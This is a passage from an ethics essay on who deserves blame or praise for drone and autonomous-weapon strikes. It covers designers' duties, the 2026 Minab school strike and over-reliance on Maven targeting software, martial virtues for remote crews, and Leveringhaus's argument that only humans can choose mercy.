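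Miller's account fits a justified strike better than a mistaken one. He defines a joint action by an end that the participants share. In his example, they want to kill the man if and only if he is laying a bomb. If he turns out to be a farmer digging a ditch, they have not achieved that end, and an engineer who left the manufacturer ten years earlier may never have shared it. Whether any of them is blameworthy then depends mostly on what each should have known or done. Miller himself distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy, so his account leaves largely open how to divide the blame.

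Leveringhaus also makes a more practical suggestion, that a military can close some gaps in responsibility by redesigning people's roles. For example, it could make a particular officer responsible for removing outdated entries from a target list. That officer would have a clear duty beforehand, and investigators would know whom to question if a strike relied on an old entry.

### What designers owe the operator

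Designers can cause deaths without anyone misusing their product. In 2007 a malfunctioning robotic gun in South Africa killed nine soldiers and seriously injured fourteen. Royakkers and Olsthoorn want to make developers legally liable for such harm under certain conditions, because developers know the technology best and are best placed to prevent it. In practice, they write, designers are rarely held responsible for military accidents caused by poor design.

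Sparrow thinks a designer who has disclosed a weapon's limitation is no longer responsible if a commander uses it anyway. Royakkers and Olsthoorn reply that some limitations, such as an inability to tell civilians from soldiers, might make a weapon too dangerous to bring to a battlefield. In the case of the 100 vehicles, a designer who reports the 5 per cent error rate has at least given the commander the information needed to decide, but one who conceals it deserves much of the blame for the five civilian vehicles.

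In 2015, Leveringhaus and de Greef argued that engineers owe more than disclosure. Engineers must also consider how a system affects its operator's moral perception, and must avoid distorting or needlessly restricting it. They proposed a partnership in which human and machine assess the situation in parallel. The machine keeps calculating its own assessment even when the operator is working on the same object, and the system stores the two assessments separately so that the operator can compare them. A difference between them may alert the operator to a missed fact.

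"Working agreements" settle in advance which tasks the operator and the machine will each do. An operator might let the machine identify radar installations, which have clear characteristics, and identify more ambiguous objects themselves. The operator is responsible for the terms of the agreement, so someone who gives the machine a task it does badly may be at fault before the mission begins. Leveringhaus and de Greef acknowledge that this raises questions of foresight and negligence but leave them open.

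De Greef and colleagues had tested the idea with eight navy officers. The officers liked the division of labour, especially under pressure, and were relieved that they could concentrate on the harder tasks. Some did not fully agree with the machine's interpretation but said that they understood, accepted and respected it. These reactions suggest that officers would be willing to use such a system, but they are little evidence of whether officers would kill fewer civilians with it. A test with eight people could also easily miss a fairly common problem. If one officer in ten had serious trouble with the system, a random group of eight would include none of them about 43 per cent of the time.

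It is also unclear whether the officers accepted the machine's assessment because they had learned something from it or because they had stopped challenging it. Parallel assessments are only as independent as their sources. If the human and the machine both rely on the same outdated map, their assessments will match and both be wrong.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile whose crew normally sets the target before launch, so the case is more relevant to programmers and commanders than to drone operators. In May, Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged that the Pentagon's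 inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. The mission also concluded that the Americans had aimed at the school building, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the military facility next door, as Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*. This rules out a stray missile, but the Americans could still have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school.

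The Pentagon had not published its findings as of 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Lawmakers say a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it, according to Egypt Independent. They demanded the release of the findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

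What went wrong inside the military is therefore known mainly from the press, often second-hand:

- **A missed note.** An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the targeting systems did not exchange data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes this to the Los Angeles Times.
- **Ignored warnings.** Senior commanders reportedly bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was outdated. Iranian state media relayed this from CNN in Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026).
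- **Too much trust in software.** Bloomberg's sources blamed old imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

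In March, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably ordinary human error, not new technology. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because trusting software too much is also a human error. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

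If the press accounts are broadly right, Minab is a case of many hands. The analyst who wrote the note did what the job required. Whoever entered the target may have a good excuse. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. But public information showed a school there, and newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. The excuse is much weaker for anyone whose job was to look for such changes.

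Designers would share the blame if they knew that analysts' notes might not reach the people choosing targets and did nothing about it. The reports don't establish whether the fault lay in Palantir's product, in older military databases or in the way the Pentagon connected them, so they don't justify blaming the company's engineers.

Commanders who knowingly bypassed warnings about old intelligence would be the clearest individual case of recklessness. It would be enough that they knew some entries were likely to be wrong and knew they could check them, even if they did not know that this particular entry was a school.

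Senior officials chose the pace of the campaign and the number of people available to check targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. At that pace, the error rate has to fall by 90% to keep the daily number of wrongful strikes the same. Officials who cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians while increasing the pace would have had reason to expect the error rate to rise.

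## Whether drone crews and programmers can be praised

Backward-looking responsibility covers praise as well as blame, under much the same conditions. The operator who approves all 100 labelled vehicles without looking gets 95 right, but deserves no praise for those 95 because the operator did nothing to find out what they were. A responsibility gap, as Leveringhaus describes it, would leave nobody to praise or blame.

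Armed forces have found it hard to decide what credit drone crews deserve. As US defence secretary, Leon Panetta announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone operators that would have outranked the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. The Pentagon cancelled it in April 2013 after an outcry. In *Drones, courage, and military culture*, Sparrow (2015) takes the resistance as a sign that many Americans, military and civilian, don't believe that operators are really at war.

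The publisher's summary of Leveringhaus's chapter lists the martial virtues soldiers are praised for: physical courage, sacrifice, stoicism, loyalty, patriotism and professionalism. It doesn't include his view on which of these an operator or a programmer can show, so what follows applies his list but is not his verdict.

### The list at a distance

Physical courage is the hardest of the six to find in a control room. In *War without virtue?*, Sparrow (2013) understands courage as the ability to face fear and overcome it, and someone flying a drone from thousands of kilometres away has nothing to fear if it crashes. In *Ethics for Drone Operators*, Peter Olsthoorn also observes that operators don't seem to need any physical courage. But this depends on the war. American units that flew drones from forward bases in Afghanistan could come under mortar fire, and many Ukrainian pilots work so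 close to the front that they are in almost constant danger. An enemy with cruise missiles might also attack the home bases, though Sparrow remarks that the janitors there would then need courage too.

Operators can show moral courage, which is the willingness to do right at a personal cost. The philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick has defended them on this ground, and by 2015 Sparrow agreed that it takes moral courage to refuse an illegal order to kill, since refusing may ruin an operator's career. He still doubts that this is *martial* courage, because then the bravest warriors might be deserters and conscientious objectors. That is a fair point about who should get medals, but it has little bearing on responsibility. Paramedics also need moral courage, and people don't value it less because paramedics aren't soldiers.

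Loyalty is more contested. Sparrow ties it to bearing risks and making sacrifices for one's comrades, and drone operators work alongside their colleagues but do not fight alongside them. But armies also teach loyalty to a regiment, a country or a constitution, and a crew that protects troops on the ground is acting for its comrades even if it never meets them. Distance does make loyalty harder to recognise, because a loyal operator and one who is merely doing the job will behave the same way when helping requires no sacrifice.

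Stoicism is also hard to judge. A crew that watches a house patiently through a long, dull shift shows some of it, but calm at the moment of killing may be either self-command or indifference. Patriotism is a motive that doesn't depend on distance, so a programmer can have it as easily as an infantryman, but it doesn't make a wrongful strike praiseworthy.

Professionalism is the military virtue that still applies best to drone crews. It is also the one most available to programmers, including Coker's "warrior geek", who may never face danger but can still take proper precautions. The scholar Neil Renic argues that ideas of the good warrior have already shifted towards professionalism. As submarines, snipers and bombers made killing safer for those doing it, soldiers came to base their moral standing less on exposure to danger and more on restraint and respect for the rules.

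### Whether safety makes the martial virtues obsolete

Sparrow's deeper worry is that a military which fights more and more from offices will lack courage when it needs it, because virtues, like skills, need practice. He also feels there is something dishonourable about killing people on a screen who can't shoot back, but admits that this intuition is very hard to justify. His best guess is that it reflects a fear of more wars, because as long as fighting takes courage, people will fight only for causes they think are worth it. If so, the intuition gives governments a reason to be wary of drones, but it doesn't justify denying credit to an operator who uses one carefully.

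Marcus Schulzke argues, more radically, that remote crews should rely mainly on rules. Unlike a soldier under fire, they have time to interpret rules, and a superior can check whether someone followed a rule more easily than whether someone acted from good character.

In *Virtues and Rules in War*, Andrew Rebera and Nathan Gabriel Wood (2025) think that both Sparrow and Schulzke exaggerate the disruption. On courage, they cite the psychologist Norman Dixon, a lieutenant in the Second World War, who thought that most men fear disgrace more than death or injury. Military training has therefore always had to deal with more than physical fear. On honour, they point out that soldiers may fire on enemies who are running away and can't shoot back at that moment, because those enemies may regroup and attack. They also argue that where a rule is hard to interpret, following it takes as much judgement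 as acting virtuously, so switching to rules gains little.

They use a case from Ukraine to show that mercy is still possible. Sparrow takes mercy to mean sparing, out of compassion, someone whom one could justifiably kill. Sparrow doubts that remote crews can do this, partly because they often decide as a committee and partly because a screen may not convey enough of a person to arouse compassion. In 2023 Ukrainian drones hunted a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, through his trenches until he came out, raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated to strike. Officers of the 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred briefly and ordered his capture. The pilot who first made contact with Anitin said afterwards, "I still felt sorry for him".

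Anitin's surrender to Ukrainian drone pilots is good evidence that someone can feel compassion through a screen. It is much weaker evidence about crews who kill in complete safety, since many Ukrainian pilots are in danger, as Rebera and Wood acknowledge in a footnote. One surrender also doesn't show how often pilots ignore attempts to surrender. And the case isn't purely one of mercy, because the laws of war protect soldiers who surrender. If Anitin's surrender was genuine and clear, the pilots had a duty to spare him. They deserve credit mainly for giving the benefit of the doubt to a man they had reason to distrust.

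Rebera and Wood accept that remote crews have fewer excuses than soldiers in battle. The same reasoning seems to make praise harder for these crews to earn. It is difficult for a soldier to hold fire while someone is shooting at him, but an operator who waits ten minutes for a street to empty is doing what anyone out of danger ought to do.

Automation creates some new ways to earn praise. Rebera and Wood think people who work with AI need intellectual virtues, such as staying alert to a system's limits and not trusting an algorithm over a subordinate who knows better. In the Minab school case, a reviewer who had found the analyst's overlooked note and insisted on a second look would have deserved a good deal of praise, even though the reviewer was in no danger.

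### What an operator has to lose

The remaining virtue on the list is sacrifice, and whether an operator can show it depends on how much the work harms them. In *Drones Risk and Moral Injury*, Christian Enemark argues that the harm may be serious. He distinguishes post-traumatic stress disorder, which he traces to fear for one's own life, from moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame about what one has done to others. A study of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators found symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder in 4.3 per cent of them, compared with 10 to 18 per cent of personnel returning from deployment. On Enemark's definitions, one would expect a lower rate among people who are physically safe, and the figure is little evidence of how many of them feel guilty.

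Enemark gives several reasons why they might. Soldiers have traditionally felt entitled to kill partly because they risk being killed, and a drone operator lacks that justification. Operators in Nevada may also kill someone during a shift and then drive home to their families, so they keep returning to a world where killing is forbidden. And they may spend days watching a man on camera as he drinks tea or does his laundry before they kill him.

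Brandon Bryant, who operated the camera and targeting laser on American drones from 2007 to 2011, called his condition moral injury. He later described one of his crew's attacks as "cowardly murder". The crew had followed five men carrying explosives through Afghanistan, waited for them to go to sleep, and killed them.

A few public testimonies can't establish how common such reactions are, and Enemark aims to explain the risk rather than measure it. But the testimonies do show that a physically safe operator still has something to lose. Suffering harm is different from making a sacrifice, however. Bryant's guilt suggests that he has a conscience, but he plainly doesn't find what he did admirable, and it would be odd to praise him for bearing the guilt of an act he considers murder. An operator who knows the risk and accepts it to protect soldiers under fire has a better claim to have sacrificed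 something. Enemark thinks such missions are also easier to live with than targeted killings, which may take place when no one is in immediate danger. Programmers have a weaker claim still, since they usually have no camera feed and never see the person who dies.

### Declining to kill

In his separate 2016 book, *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons*, Leveringhaus argues that only a human being can choose not to go through with an attack. He calls this the Argument from Human Agency and restated it in his 2022 essay. Soldiers can refuse an order to kill, and throughout history many have failed to fire on the enemy even under orders. An autonomous weapon also has a kind of agency, because it responds to and changes its surroundings, but once it has selected a human target it will attack. No human is involved at the moment of the strike who could revise the decision to kill.

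Enemark takes an example of what could be lost from Michael Walzer's work on just war. A sniper in the First World War had a German soldier in his sights but was reluctant to shoot because the man was taking a bath. Under the ordinary rules of war, the German was a legitimate target with no right to be spared, so shooting him would have broken no duty. Sparing him would still have been good, and the sniper would have deserved credit for it because nobody could have demanded it. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. A drone operator watching the same man on a screen could also spare him, but a programmer could not, because the programmer sets the mission before there is a man in a bath to see.

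Some defenders of autonomous weapons would say that this overlooks the human who programs them. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) rejects criticisms that rest on human qualities such as compassion. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to his article, reports his view that a human decides which kinds of people and objects the machine will attack. It questions whether programming a machine whose exact actions nobody can know is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. Heller's point helps with blame, since it identifies someone who made a choice, but it doesn't help with mercy, which is a response to a particular person.

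One of three challenges Leveringhaus raises to his own argument is that enemy combatants have no moral claim against being killed, so it is unclear why anyone should sometimes spare them. He answers that morality involves more than rights. Killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, especially in war, where people often die merely because they were in the wrong place at the wrong time. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* makes a similar case that mercy is a good people can still do in war. But not every act of restraint is admirable, since an operator who spares a man on his way to plant a bomb shows him mercy but endangers the people who will walk past it.

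Another objection is that the argument comes too late, because modern weapons have already distanced soldiers from the people they kill. Leveringhaus replies that even a high-altitude bomber pilot has to decide whether to press the button, whereas once someone launches an autonomous weapon, no person makes that decision. He accepts that a weapon is hardly better than an autonomous one if its operator has almost no power to override it. He concludes that many established weapons are more troubling than people assume.

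The last challenge is the most serious. If sparing an enemy isn't a duty, other considerations can outweigh the chance to do it. Suppose that soldiers attacking a position would spare two of the enemy but kill 50, and that an autonomous weapon would force a surrender after killing 20. Insisting on human soldiers would then mean 30 more deaths for the sake of two acts of mercy. Leveringhaus concedes that such trade-offs may be permissible. He maintains that something is still lost when a machine replaces a human, and that defenders of the machine must show a large humanitarian gain, but he doesn't specify how large. *Bez prawa do litości* (2020), a Polish review of arguments from human dignity, reaches the compatible conclusion that the absence of mercy is a valid objection to autonomous weapons but not enough to justify a global ban. Leveringhaus avoids resting his argument on dignity.

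His answers don't address the fact that soldiers can also abuse their freedom to depart from an order. Blackman, the marine who shot a wounded prisoner, used his agency to kill a man he had a duty to spare. A machine that can't show mercy can't act out of hatred either. The value of human agency on the battlefield therefore depends on how often soldiers use it to spare people and how often they use it to murder them.

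A different objection is that human and machine agency can't be cleanly separated. Some philosophers of technology hold that people and their tools act together, so a decision may belong to the combination. A drone operator sees only what the sensors pick up and the software selects, perhaps with the man in the bath already labeled a combatant. This makes the contrast between a piloted drone and an autonomous weapon less sharp than Leveringhaus suggests, but the contrast remains because only the piloted drone has someone who can stop it. The objection matters more for how much credit the operator deserves. If the software flags a target as a possible civilian and the operator calls off the strike, the designers who built in the warning deserve some of the praise. An operator who notices something the software missed and calls off the strike against its recommendation deserves much more of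 the praise.
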